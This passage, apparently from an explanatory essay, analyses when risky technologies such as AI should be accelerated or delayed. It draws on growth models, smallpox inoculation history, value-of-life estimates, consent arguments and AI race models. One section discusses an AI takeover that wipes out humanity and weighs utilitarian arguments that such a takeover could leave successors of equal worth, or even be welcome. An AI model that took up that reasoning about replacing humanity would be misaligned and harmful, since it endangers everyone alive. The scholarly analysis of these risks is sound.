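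In their model, a planner decides what share *x* of possible consumption people may enjoy and gives up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

*h* = *c* × *A*^*p* × *x*^*q*,

where *A* is again the level of technology, *c* is a constant, and *p* and *q* are positive. Technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but the planner can offset this by reducing *x*. At first the planner gives up nothing, so the danger grows with technology. Later the sacrifice becomes worthwhile, and from then on the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard rate falls.

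Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if two conditions hold. The first is that *q* is larger than *p*, so society could reduce the danger by freezing consumption at its present level and spending all further growth on safety. Otherwise, only ever-deeper poverty could prevent a catastrophe. The second is that *η*, which measures how quickly the harm from a loss grows as people get poorer, is above 1, as in Martin and Pindyck's formula. Each doubling of consumption then adds less to welfare than the one before, so safety becomes more attractive by comparison.

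When both conditions hold, acceleration helps in two ways. Society spends less time at each level of technology, and the prospect of a richer future gives the planner a reason to take more care now. *ζ* can even be somewhat above 1, because a planner who is already paying for safety responds to riskier growth by paying more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that brief accelerations then reduce transition risk as long as

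*ζ* < 1 + *q*/(*η* − 1).

They warn that their formula exaggerates this effect because it assumes that every safety measure costs the same no matter how many simultaneous experiments it protects against. That is true of testing wastewater for signs of an outbreak, but not of safety equipment that every laboratory has to buy for itself.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a similar tradeoff in an earlier version of the model. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous until society is safe enough, but it may reduce the number of dangerous years.

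In the simulation with a 65 percent chance of survival, the hazard rate keeps rising until around 2050. It then falls, but in the long run by only about 0.4 percent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. More than nine-tenths of the remaining risk comes after the peak. Permanently doubling the growth rate would raise the chance of survival to at least 80 percent, a large gain that would be spread over centuries.

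A reader in an online discussion of an early draft of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* asked why many of its graphs covered hundreds of years when people discussing AI risk usually look 20 to 100 years ahead. The timescale matters because a danger that arrives within ten years leaves little time for people to become rich enough to pay for much more safety. If AI made them rich much sooner, governments would have to change their policies just as fast.

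### Safety that follows the calendar

Policy doesn't always respond to wealth or technology. Negotiating a treaty, training inspectors and passing a law may take about as long however quickly laboratories work. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example showing that their result can reverse when policy doesn't respond.

They let the hazard rate be *A* × *x*, where *x* now depends only on the date and falls as safety policy improves, according to *x* = 1/(1 + *t*)². If technology grows slowly, as the square root of 1 + *t*, policy improves faster than technology becomes more dangerous. The cumulative risk over all time is then 2, which leaves a 13.5 percent chance of survival. If acceleration makes technology grow as (1 + *t*)^1.5 instead, the hazard rate still falls, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

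Suppose a technology will arrive in 2040 and be dangerous until an inspection system is ready in 2050. At 0.2 percent a year, the total risk is about 2 percent. If companies build the technology in 2035 and the inspection system still isn't ready until 2050, the total risk is about 3 percent, because acceleration has lengthened the dangerous period from 10 years to 15.

Faster AI progress speeds up some safety work but not all of it. Better AI may help engineers find flaws in other AI systems, but it can't make a parliament meet more often. The case for acceleration gets weaker as safety depends more on slow institutions.

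Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their results may not hold if policy is far from the best available, and they cite work arguing that governments already spend too little on preventing existential catastrophes. They also say they are not arguing against regulation. One of the main reasons growth reduces risk in their model is that it brings severe regulation sooner.

People who use their work can leave out this caveat. Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter article about the 2024 paper, ends by warning that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". The article supports some safety measures, but it doesn't mention the calendar example or the uncertainty about transition risk. The paper's model also concerns a general speeding up of technology, so it doesn't show that accelerating AI alone would be safe.

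### Does the danger end?

Acceleration can shorten the dangerous period only if that period eventually ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" that civilisations enter when they become able to destroy themselves, and leave if they learn to control that power. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period.

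In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher Thorstad shows how much depends on this hypothesis. In his simplest model, every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries, which is four centuries if the risk is 20 percent. Removing all of this century's risk adds just one more, because later centuries remain just as dangerous.

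Suppose the danger lasts one more century and then falls to 0.1 percent per century. The future is then worth about 800 centuries, compared with about 640 if the dangerous period lasts two centuries. Shortening that period by a century is therefore worth about 160 centuries, but only if the danger eventually falls.

Thorstad argues that the hypothesis lacks good support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted it without defending it much, and they offer the Kuznets curve as a defence. According to *Summary*, an online digest of *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers the curve the best argument for the hypothesis but objects that the version he examined treats consumption as the source of risk. The most worrying risks plausibly come from new technology, and a society that cuts its consumption may still face them.

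Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids the objection, and it does let technology raise the hazard rate directly. But the model still assumes that giving up consumption can reduce the danger enough, which is what *q* > *p* means. Thorstad's doubt still applies to dangers such as a catastrophe that one person could cause with cheap equipment, because it isn't obvious how much money would prevent it.

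Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that if the danger never fades, a catastrophe will eventually happen anyway, so acceleration can't make it more likely. They also argue that a world that stopped at today's technology would keep today's hazard rate, and any constant hazard rate eventually makes a catastrophe nearly certain. Even returning to the technology of 1924, they say, would largely mean repeating the dangers of the last hundred years.

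The word "eventually" matters a great deal because the risk from stagnation can take centuries or millennia to build up. At 0.1 percent a year, stagnation takes about 360 years to reach a 30 percent risk of catastrophe, and at 0.01 percent it takes about 3,600. In the second case, someone facing a 30 percent risk from moving ahead could reasonably prefer to wait a few centuries, even without planning to wait forever.

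A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, an online discussion, raises a related worry that speeding up may be a mistake if the risk is low now and AI is about to make it very high. The worry is justified if society can stay below the peak for a long time, or can use the time to lower it. A high peak alone doesn't justify it, because people should most want to get through a very dangerous stage quickly. The commenter also suggests spending a larger share of resources on safety without changing the growth rate, which would reduce the danger at every stage.

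Stopping technology would not keep the rest of society as it is either, and *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a post on an online forum, warns against assuming that it would. The post calls the choice between progress and stasis a risk–risk tradeoff, in which either option may be more dangerous.

### When progress brings the end closer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner mostly measure the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, regardless of when. If a catastrophe is certain, this measure is the same whether it happens early or late. They note that acceleration can shorten the time humanity has left if the danger never fades enough for humanity to survive indefinitely.

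Ord examines how much the date matters in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), an essay published by the research group Forethought. He imagines a burst of progress that puts science, the economy, culture and morals a year ahead of where they would have been. Whether this is good depends on what eventually ends human history.

Suppose humanity has ten years left and the quality of life rises by 1 each year, from 1 to 10, for a total of 55. Now suppose a burst of progress lets people skip the first level and start at 2. If an asteroid will end history on a fixed date, they still get ten years, with values from 2 to 11, and the total rises to 65. But if a fatal invention will end history as soon as technology reaches a certain level, the end comes a year earlier. People then get nine years, with values from 2 to 10, and the total falls to 54.

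Ord puts natural disasters and the death of the sun in the first group, and nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow decline into bureaucracy in the second, where progress brings the end closer. He doesn't claim to know which kind of ending is more likely, and he says he isn't arguing against progress. He complains that historians can show in great detail how progress has improved life without considering whether it also shortens the future. Economists often miss the problem because they model progress as continuing forever, so there is always another good year to bring forward.

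The fatal invention is an extreme case of transition risk, with *ζ* = 1. Speed affects only when it kills everyone. Speed doesn't change the size of smaller transition risks either. If a technology has a 10 percent chance of causing extinction whenever it is introduced, introducing it in 2050 instead of 2060 leaves the risk at 10 percent. In the bad case, extinction comes ten years earlier. In the good case, people get the benefits ten years earlier and avoid ten years of the background risk that the technology removes.

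This argument is strong only if the background risk is mostly human-made. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. Ord likewise thinks that there is little natural risk for progress to reduce, and that progress seems to be adding larger risks. Escaping asteroids and supervolcanoes a few years sooner can't justify even a 0.01% transition risk.

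### Speeding up only the protective technologies

Besides changing the overall speed of progress, governments and companies can try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones, a strategy known as differential technological development. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

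Suppose that easy-to-use tools for designing pathogens arrive in 2035 and vaccines that defeat any new pathogen arrive in 2045. The hazard rate is 0.2 percent a year between those dates and negligible before and after.

| Change | Pathogen tools | Vaccines | Risk in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2035 | 2045 | 2% |
| Both five years earlier | 2030 | 2040 | 2% |
| Double speed from 2035 | 2035 | 2040 | 1% |
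| Only vaccines five years earlier | 2035 | 2040 | 1% |
| Only pathogen tools five years earlier | 2030 | 2045 | 3% |
| Pathogen tools five years later | 2040 | 2045 | 1% |

Moving both dates forward by the same amount doesn't improve safety, because the dangerous period is just as long. Doubling the speed of all research from 2035 halves that period, but speeding up only the vaccines has the same effect without accelerating any other dangerous technology. Delaying the pathogen tools works equally well, so the case for differential development can support slowing some research.

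Ord points out that if advancing everything would be bad overall, but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. This is awkward for supporters of progress in general. Technology and economic growth made nuclear weapons and climate change possible, so they may be among the parts to delay, while moral and institutional progress may deserve more support.

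It is often difficult to separate the two kinds of technology. The knowledge that helps a biologist design a vaccine may also help someone else make a virus more dangerous. AI is even harder to classify, because the same system can look for software weaknesses to help an owner repair them or an attacker break in. Developers can sometimes separate the uses even when both depend on the same knowledge, for example by giving vaccine researchers access to a biological AI system before the public gets it.

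An advocate of accelerating AI may answer that AI is the protective technology. This argument works only if the particular systems companies are hurrying to build would provide that protection. If a narrower system built for biology would provide most of it, differential development favours building that one first.

### Would slowing down cause a faster jump later?

Some advocates argue that AI companies should continue quickly now because sudden progress later would be dangerous. Computer chips keep improving and companies keep buying them, so a pause in AI development could leave a large stock of unused computing power, called a compute overhang. Developers could use it all at once when the pause ended, and AI would advance suddenly. OpenAI argued in 2023 that building AGI sooner would probably lead to a slower and safer final stage, partly because the overhang would be smaller.

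We can estimate the size of such a jump from Gan's figures. He cites research finding that the computing power used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s, and he assumes that a company's total computing power will grow at the same rate. In his main scenario, quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. At full speed, the advance he models takes 18 months.

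If the company stops for a year and then gives research its usual share of the computers, the same advance takes about 11 months. The year's pause therefore delays the final system by just over five months. On these assumptions, the overhang removes more than half of the year's delay.

Whether the jump is more dangerous depends on *ζ*. In Gan's model, the risk of building a stronger system doesn't depend on speed, so the faster advance adds no transition risk. People who fear the jump must believe that *ζ* is above 1, but if it is, going fast today is dangerous for the same reason. If *ζ* is 2 and society has twenty years to reach a certain technology, stopping for ten years and then advancing at twice the steady pace carries double the transition risk of advancing steadily for all twenty. The overhang is therefore a good reason not to stop and then rush, but steady, slower development avoids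 that too.

A regulator could also prevent the sprint. Gan points out that after a year's pause, the company could repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which would leave the other three-eighths for safety research. The jump happens only if the company is allowed to put everything it has saved up into building stronger systems.

The growth in computing power also weakens the claim that moving quickly uses up the overhang. If the supply has kept doubling every six months since OpenAI made its argument, it is now more than a hundred times as large. Companies that succeed with AI have more money and more reason to buy chips, so accelerating development can increase the supply that the argument treats as a danger. A long pause might reduce it, because fewer companies would pay for data centres they weren't allowed to use fully.

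A short pause is different, since factories and data centres already under construction would probably open anyway. A regulator would then need a limit that stays in force after the pause and a way to check compliance. Inspectors can find large data centres fairly easily, but they would also have to find out whether the chips were being used to serve customers, test for safety or train the next system.

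## Decide what counts as a loss and who may impose it

Binder's timing rule depends only on whether humanity survives. Two people who accept all its numbers can still disagree about when to deploy a technology, because they count different things as losses or because one of them thinks nobody has the right to take the risk. Both disagreements came up in the eighteenth century, when doctors began to inoculate people against smallpox.

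### The dispute over inoculation

Smallpox killed about one person in thirteen in eighteenth-century Europe, most of them children. Doctors inoculated people by putting material from a smallpox sore into their skin. This usually caused a mild illness followed by lifelong immunity, but it sometimes killed the patient. *The prevention and eradication of smallpox* quotes Voltaire as saying that other Europeans thought the English mad for giving their children a certain disease to prevent an uncertain one, while the English thought it unnatural to leave children to die of smallpox later.

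In 1760 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli compared the two dangers in a paper for the Paris Academy of Sciences, which *An attempt at a new analysis of the mortality caused by smallpox* (Bernoulli and Blower, 2004) reprints in English with a modern commentary. Records didn't show how old people were when they died of smallpox. Bernoulli therefore assumed that, at any age, one in eight of the people who had not yet had the disease caught it each year, and that one in eight of those died. From this he worked out what share of the people alive at age *x* had never had smallpox:

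8 / (7e^(*x*/8) + 1).

At age ten, for example, the share is 31 percent. He could then use a table of deaths from Breslau to estimate how many people died of smallpox at each age. He removed those deaths and assumed that the people spared would die of other causes at the usual rate.

Bernoulli calculated that out of 1,300 newborns, 565 would reach the age of 25 if smallpox persisted and 644 would without it. Life expectancy at birth would rise from 26 years 7 months to 29 years 9 months without the disease. If inoculation killed one child in 200, which he considered the very worst case, life expectancy would still be 29 years 7 months. He also calculated that inoculating newborns would lengthen the average life as long as it killed fewer than 100 in 943, or about 10.6 percent. This limit is lower than the 12.5 percent who died when they caught smallpox, because inoculation would kill at birth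 and smallpox killed later.

The French mathematician d'Alembert replied at the Academy that November. As Gosztonyi explains in *How history of mathematics can help to face a crisis situation* (2021), d'Alembert favoured inoculation but didn't think average life expectancy could settle the question. Inoculation could kill within weeks, while smallpox might not come for years. A man of thirty, in what d'Alembert considered the best part of life, might refuse to risk dying now for three or four extra years in old age. The man didn't have to base his decision on the average, even though a government could reasonably care about it.

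D'Alembert misunderstood the average. In Bernoulli's calculation, almost all the benefit goes to the hundred or so children in every 1,300 who would have died of smallpox, and they gain about 41 years each. The danger to children was also immediate. On Bernoulli's assumptions, a child who had not had smallpox had a 1 in 64 chance of dying of it within a year, three times the risk from inoculation. D'Alembert did have a reason to doubt those assumptions, since he thought the chances of catching smallpox and dying of it varied with age.

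He was right, though, that adding up years of life involves a moral choice. Bernoulli didn't treat all years as equal. He compared a thousand children who all live to twenty with a thousand of whom half die in the cradle and half live to forty. Both groups live 20,000 years in total. Bernoulli thought the second group better for the state because it would have more adults to work and raise children. For the same reason, he would have accepted inoculation even at the break-even risk. The parents of those children might well prefer the first group. In a public lecture of the same year, *Reflexions sur les avantages de l’inoculation*, Bernoulli remarked that, for society's purposes, it would be better if children who were going to die before sixteen had never been born.

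### What a year of delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.75 percent of everyone alive. Suppose a new technology would prevent practically all of these deaths, as some people hope superintelligence would by curing disease and ageing. On the person-affecting view, delaying it by a year would then be about as bad as a 0.75 percent risk of extinction, because each means about 62 million expected deaths among people who already exist.

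If the technology would prevent only half the deaths, a year's delay is equivalent to an extinction risk of about 0.38 percent. The conversion also counts every death equally, although most people who die in a given year are old. If they would otherwise have lived another 15 years on average, and the victims of an extinction would have lived another 40, a year's delay is equivalent to a risk of 0.28 percent. Someone who expects the technology to let everyone live for centuries would reject this adjustment, because the old would then have as much to lose as the young.

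On the impersonal view, a year's delay is a tiny loss compared with extinction. The best-known argument for this is Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which starts from the huge number of people who could live if humanity spread through space. Every year of delay loses some of those lives, but Bostrom still recommends putting safety ahead of speed, because extinction would lose all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a one-year delay loses a billionth of it, while a 1 percent risk of extinction loses a hundredth in expectation. Removing one percentage point of risk would therefore be worth a delay of about ten million years.

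The two views lead to very different answers in Binder's model. For someone who counts only the living, the background hazard includes the deaths that the technology would prevent. If it would prevent nearly all deaths, *λ* rises from 0.1 to 0.85 percent a year. The next table assumes, as before, that the transition risk falls by 10 percent a year.

| What counts as a loss | Deploy once the risk is down to | Best wait if today's risk is 5% | Best wait if today's risk is 20% |
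|---|---|---|---|
| Only the end of humanity | 1.0% | 16 years | 30 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, if the technology prevents half of them | 4.5% | 1 year | 15 years |
| Deaths of people now alive, if the technology prevents nearly all of them | 7.8% | none | 9 years |

Bostrom's 2026 paper mainly uses the person-affecting view, which counts only losses to the living. On that view, a technology with a 5 percent risk should go ahead today, but one that starts with a 20 percent risk should wait nine years. If future generations count too, even the technology with a 5 percent risk should wait 16 years.

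Many people care about both the living and future generations. If they count every possible future life, even at a heavy discount, they will end up close to the first row. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, cites Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future people on Earth, which is more than a million for each person alive now. Even if each of them counted for a thousandth as much as a living person, they would outweigh the living by more than a thousand to one. Häggström considers this argument an impractical detour. He thinks AI could kill everyone now alive by 2030, and that this is reason enough to be careful.

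### Whether AI would leave an empty future

The argument from future generations assumes that nothing of value would follow if AI wiped out humanity. Some utilitarians who favour acceleration question this. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to build a new civilisation, but an AI that took over the world might build one itself. If the AIs in it were conscious, their lives could matter as much as human lives. Someone who counts all welfare equally would then have no reason to prefer a human future, and preferring one would be a bias towards their own species. The remaining loss would be the deaths of the people alive at the time, but a delay would harm those same people by depriving them of new cures.

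A utilitarian who accepted this argument would count extinction from a pandemic or nuclear war as worse than an AI takeover, because only the takeover might leave successors. That makes the case for acceleration stronger.

But the argument works only if an AI civilisation would be worth about as much as a human one. Nobody knows whether AIs would be conscious or care about anything worthwhile. The utilitarians who make the argument reply that an AI civilisation could just as easily be better than ours, so without evidence we shouldn't assume it would be worse.

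On the scale of *Astronomical Waste*, however, even a slight expected shortfall matters. Suppose people expect an AI civilisation to be worth 99 percent as much as a human one. A 1 percent risk of a takeover then loses a ten-thousandth of the future's value, which is 100,000 times what a year's delay loses. The loss to future generations is negligible only if the two expected values are almost exactly equal. If the AI civilisation would be better, a consistent utilitarian should welcome the takeover, which many people would see as a reason to doubt utilitarianism. Most people aren't impartial utilitarians, so they can also object simply because they want humanity to survive.

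### Why longer life counts for more than wealth

Advocates of acceleration hope that AI will make people much richer as well as healthier. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final version 2024), Jones asks how much risk of extinction these benefits could justify. His answer depends mainly on risk aversion, the *η* in Martin and Pindyck's formula, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

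When risk aversion is 1, which economists call log utility, every doubling of income improves life by the same amount, however rich people already are. When it is 2 or 3, quality of life approaches a ceiling as income grows. Comfortable people then have little to gain from more money and much to lose by dying, so they avoid the gamble.

In Jones's first model, AI makes people 10 percent richer each year, with a 1 percent risk of extinction for every year they use it. He values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, or six times what that person consumes in a year. Society should keep using the AI as long as

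yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < yearly growth,

where the value of life is measured in years of consumption. At first the left side is 1 percent times six, or 6 percent, so using the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, they will give up more years' consumption to stay alive, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten.

With log utility, society should use the AI for 40 years, by which time people are 55 times as rich and have run a 33 percent risk of extinction. If risk aversion is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and have run a 4 percent risk. If the AI carries a 2 percent risk each year instead of 1 percent, society should never use it, even with log utility, because a 2 percent risk of losing a life valued at six times consumption outweighs 10 percent growth.

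Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at the start. The next table shows the highest risk worth taking, depending on whether AI brings 10 percent growth or immediate infinite wealth, and on whether it also halves the death rate.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
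| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In slides for a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises the acceptable risks as 33 percent with log utility, 2 percent or less with more risk aversion, and 25 percent if AI also halves the death rate. The "2 percent or less" fits a risk aversion of 3, but the limit in the earlier tables is between 4 and 5 percent at a risk aversion of 2.

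Jones's assumptions show why longer life makes so much difference. When risk aversion is 2, the quality of life today is 6 on his scale, and even infinite wealth can't raise it above 7. Ordinary growth would bring the average to 6.5 anyway. He starts with a life expectancy of 100 years but gives later years less weight, so a life counts as 50 years. Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy and raises the weighted total to about 67 years.

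| Future | Weighted years of life | Average quality | Total value | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 6.5 | 325 | – |
| Infinite wealth | 50 | 7 | 350 | 7% |
| Half the death rate | 66.7 | 6.57 | 438 | 26% |
| Both | 66.7 | 7 | 467 | 30% |

Infinite wealth would make each year of life about 8 percent better, while halving the death rate would add a third more years. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", because both change how long people can expect to live. By this measure, a person who would otherwise die of cancer cares only about the total risk and has little reason to mind whether it comes from cancer or AI.

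Jones's model treats a one in ten chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. This is a moral assumption, and Jones points out that many people would reject it. People who think extinction is worse would set the limit on acceptable risk lower.

In Jones's model, with risk aversion at 2 and infinite wealth, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if AI leaves the death rate unchanged. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. But the model compares using AI now with never using it. If society could get a safer AI in thirty years, almost all of those later generations would still have the longer lives, so the 91 percent figure doesn't justify refusing a thirty-year delay. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best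 while the risk can still fall. According to Stanford GSB Insights (2024), he doesn't regard his results as predictions or recommendations.

Even people who care only about the living have good reason to pay for safety. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's national income per person. In the 2025 slides, Jones simulates spending on AI safety with an extinction risk between 0 and 2 percent and no weight on future generations. The best amount averages about 8 percent of national income, but it is zero in a third of the simulations because the risk is too small or spending reduces it too little.

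### Who gains and who is in danger

A decision that is good on average can be clearly bad for some people. Suppose a year of safety research would cut the transition risk from 5 to 4 percent, and the technology would cure nearly every disease. An 85-year-old with a 10 percent chance of dying during that year would be better off if society went ahead now, while a 20-year-old with a 0.1 percent chance would be better off if it waited. Jones notes that income also matters, since poor people may accept gambles that rich people would refuse.

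In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) objects to adding up everyone's risks and benefits without asking who gets which. A polluting factory may bring the Swedish population more money than its health effects cost, but the neighbours bear all the danger and receive only a small share of the money. Hansson contrasts this approach with mainstream economics, in which one person's gain can't make up for another's loss. He finds combining the two especially unfair to poor people, because others can expose them to danger without their consent, but they can't take money from the rich unless the rich agree.

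Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by other people's actions. He thinks that, in all but exceptional cases, only the person's own interest can override this right. Someone who wants to expose Ms Smith to a risk has to justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is acceptable in general. An advocate of acceleration might be able to do that for the 85-year-old, but would find it harder for the 20-year-old.

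Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that people raise one another's risk of death every day, for example by driving to work or passing on the flu. This is a good answer to the claim that imposing a risk is always wrong. But drivers mostly gain from a system that lets everyone drive, and they have to pass a test and obey speed limits. The comparison shows that society can permit some risks, but it doesn't show that a driver or an AI company may set the limit alone.

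### Asking for permission

Häggström compares releasing a powerful new AI system to a taxi ride. A bridge starts to open as the taxi reaches a canal, and the driver asks the passengers whether to try jumping the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Häggström expects any sane passenger to say no. He adds that the driver at least asks, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

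The passengers' choice is easy because they would save only five minutes. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were on the other side, she might beg the driver to jump. The others might still refuse, and it isn't obvious who should decide. This version is closer to the argument for accelerating AI, in which some people need the benefits urgently and everyone would share the danger.

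In medicine, each patient can refuse treatment. Häggström accepts that this rule wouldn't work for large engineering projects, because a single objector could stop any of them, and much of the technical progress that made societies rich would never have happened. He asks instead for democratic consent, which would require elections that treat the risk from AI as a central issue and voters who are well informed about it. In August 2025, he thought neither condition had been met.

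Voters would also need to know how much risk they were approving in total. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction from AI that a person would accept. His own is 2 percent, partly because he hopes AI would save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. After 35 releases, each with a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct.

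In his lecture, Bernoulli did a similar calculation for fourteen hypothetical deadly diseases, each with an inoculation that killed one person in a hundred. A person who had all fourteen inoculations would have a 13 percent chance of dying from them. He thought this risk well worth taking, because the survivors would be safe from every disease and a quarter or more of all children already died in their first year. An advocate seeking approval for a series of AI models could make the same kind of case, but would have to state the total risk and what people would get in return.

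### Deaths on the slow path

Advocates of acceleration can reply that nobody consented to delay either. If delay causes 62 million deaths a year, many of the people who die would have chosen to take the risk of acceleration. Advocates can also ask why a company should need these people's permission to deploy a technology when a government can delay it without asking them.

One possible answer is that causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent it. D'Alembert imagined a father deciding whether to inoculate his son against smallpox. If the boy dies from the inoculation, the father has helped to kill him, and the favourable odds will not comfort him. According to Gosztonyi, people at the time asked whether such a parent was a murderer, while they could accept a death from natural smallpox as the will of God. Many people still think it is worse to push a man into a river than to fail to pull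 him out. By the same reasoning, it is worse for a company to kill people by building an AI than to let people die of cancers that the AI might have cured.

This weakens the advocates' reply but does not defeat it. If causing a death is ten times as bad as failing to prevent one, a year's delay is equivalent to a 0.075 percent risk of extinction instead of 0.75 percent. That still counts against delay, and over ten years it adds up to about 0.75 percent. Strict consequentialists would not make this adjustment.

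The distinction is also less helpful to a government that bans the technology than to a company that chooses not to build it. A bystander who holds back a lifeguard has done more than fail to save a drowning swimmer. Governments also have a duty to protect their citizens, so they can't excuse every preventable death by saying that a disease caused it.

But holding back the lifeguard would be right if he were about to drive a speedboat through a crowd of other swimmers. The drowning person's need for help doesn't entitle the lifeguard to endanger them. Similarly, a patient with kidney failure has a strong claim to treatment but no right to take a stranger's kidney. The deaths on the slow path are a good reason to ask people to accept the risk of acceleration, but they don't show that a company may impose it on people who would refuse.

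Inoculation avoids most of this problem because the person at risk also benefits, and families can decide for themselves. An inoculated person could still infect others, but Bernoulli estimated that natural smallpox was 32 times as great a source of infection as universal inoculation would be, so most neighbours would have been safer too. No family can opt out of the risk from a technology that could kill everyone, so a society has to choose one path for people who disagree.

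A vote can authorise either path, but it leaves out some of the people with most to lose. On the impersonal view, most of them haven't been born yet. Others live abroad and would have no say in an election in the United States, where the leading AI companies are based. Häggström wants strict American regulation first, soon followed by binding international agreements.

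## When the larger risk is a rival getting there first

Häggström's plan starts with regulation in one country, and many advocates of acceleration think a rival would take the lead before other countries followed. For them, the larger risk is that a hostile government or a careless company builds the technology first. Unlike an asteroid, a rival can react to a decision to speed up, and may do so by speeding up too.

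### What the rival does next

Suppose a country and its rival are building the same powerful technology, and whoever finishes first decides how the world uses it. The country's own system has a 10 percent chance of failing disastrously if its engineers rush and a 3 percent chance if they are careful. If the rival wins, there is a 40 percent chance of an equally complete loss. The total risk is

own chance of winning × own failure rate + rival's chance of winning × 40%.

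If the country is careful, each side has an even chance of finishing first, so the total risk is 1.5 + 20, or 21.5 percent. If racing cuts the rival's chance of winning to 20 percent, the total is 8 + 8, or 16 percent, and racing is better. But the rival may notice and speed up until the odds are even again. The total is then 5 + 20, or 25 percent, which is worse than being careful.

The 40 percent is larger than the 10 percent whether or not racing is the better choice, so the country can't decide by comparing those two figures alone. It also needs to know how far racing would reduce the rival's chance of winning. In this example, racing is the better choice only if it lowers that chance from 50 percent to below about 38. If the rival will either ignore the race or respond enough to restore even odds, the chance of a response has to be below about 61 percent.

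An advocate may answer that the rival will hurry regardless. Suppose a hurrying rival has an 80 percent chance of beating a careful country.

| | Rival keeps its present pace | Rival speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 21.5% | 32.6% |
| Country races | 16% | 25% |

Racing is better in both columns. If the rival faces the same figures, it will also race, and both will face a 25 percent risk instead of the 21.5 percent they would face if both took care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. For a country acting alone, the main question is whether its own pace affects the rival's. If it does, taking care carries a 21.5 percent risk and racing carries 25 percent. If the rival will race anyway, taking care carries a 32.6 percent risk and racing still carries 25 percent.

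These figures may understate the danger of a race in which both sides rush, because they hold the rival's failure rate at 40 percent. If rushing adds seven points to that rate, as it does to the country's own, the total risk of failure is 28.5 percent.

A government may also count its own defeat as a total loss, although humanity would survive it. Suppose the rival's 40 percent risk consists of a 15 percent risk of catastrophe for everyone and a 25 percent risk of defeat for the country alone. If the rival doesn't respond, racing still gives the government a lower risk of total loss than care does, 16 percent against 21.5 percent. But racing raises the risk to humanity from 9 percent to 11 percent.

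Binder's timing rule leads to the same worry. On the earlier figures, humanity should wait until the transition risk is about 1 percent, but a government that sees a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would deploy at about 9 percent. Binder adds that spreading a safety technique could therefore backfire. If the technique cuts the risk from 12 to 8 percent, the threatened government deploys. This is worse for humanity only if waiting would have led to something safer, such as a treaty.

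### How a race wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which the racers choose their own failure rates, which were given in the example.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, *c*, and the team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever precautions the losers took.

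A team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and *μ*. When *μ* is large, the outcome of the race depends mostly on capability, so a team gains little by skimping on safety. When *μ* is 1, the weakest possible team could match the strongest by dropping all its precautions while the strongest kept all of its own.

Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds another's success. Each team values its own success at 1, another team's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

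Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that gives up a small amount of safety, *ε*, raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with *n* teams it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the cost balance when

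*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*),

and if this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

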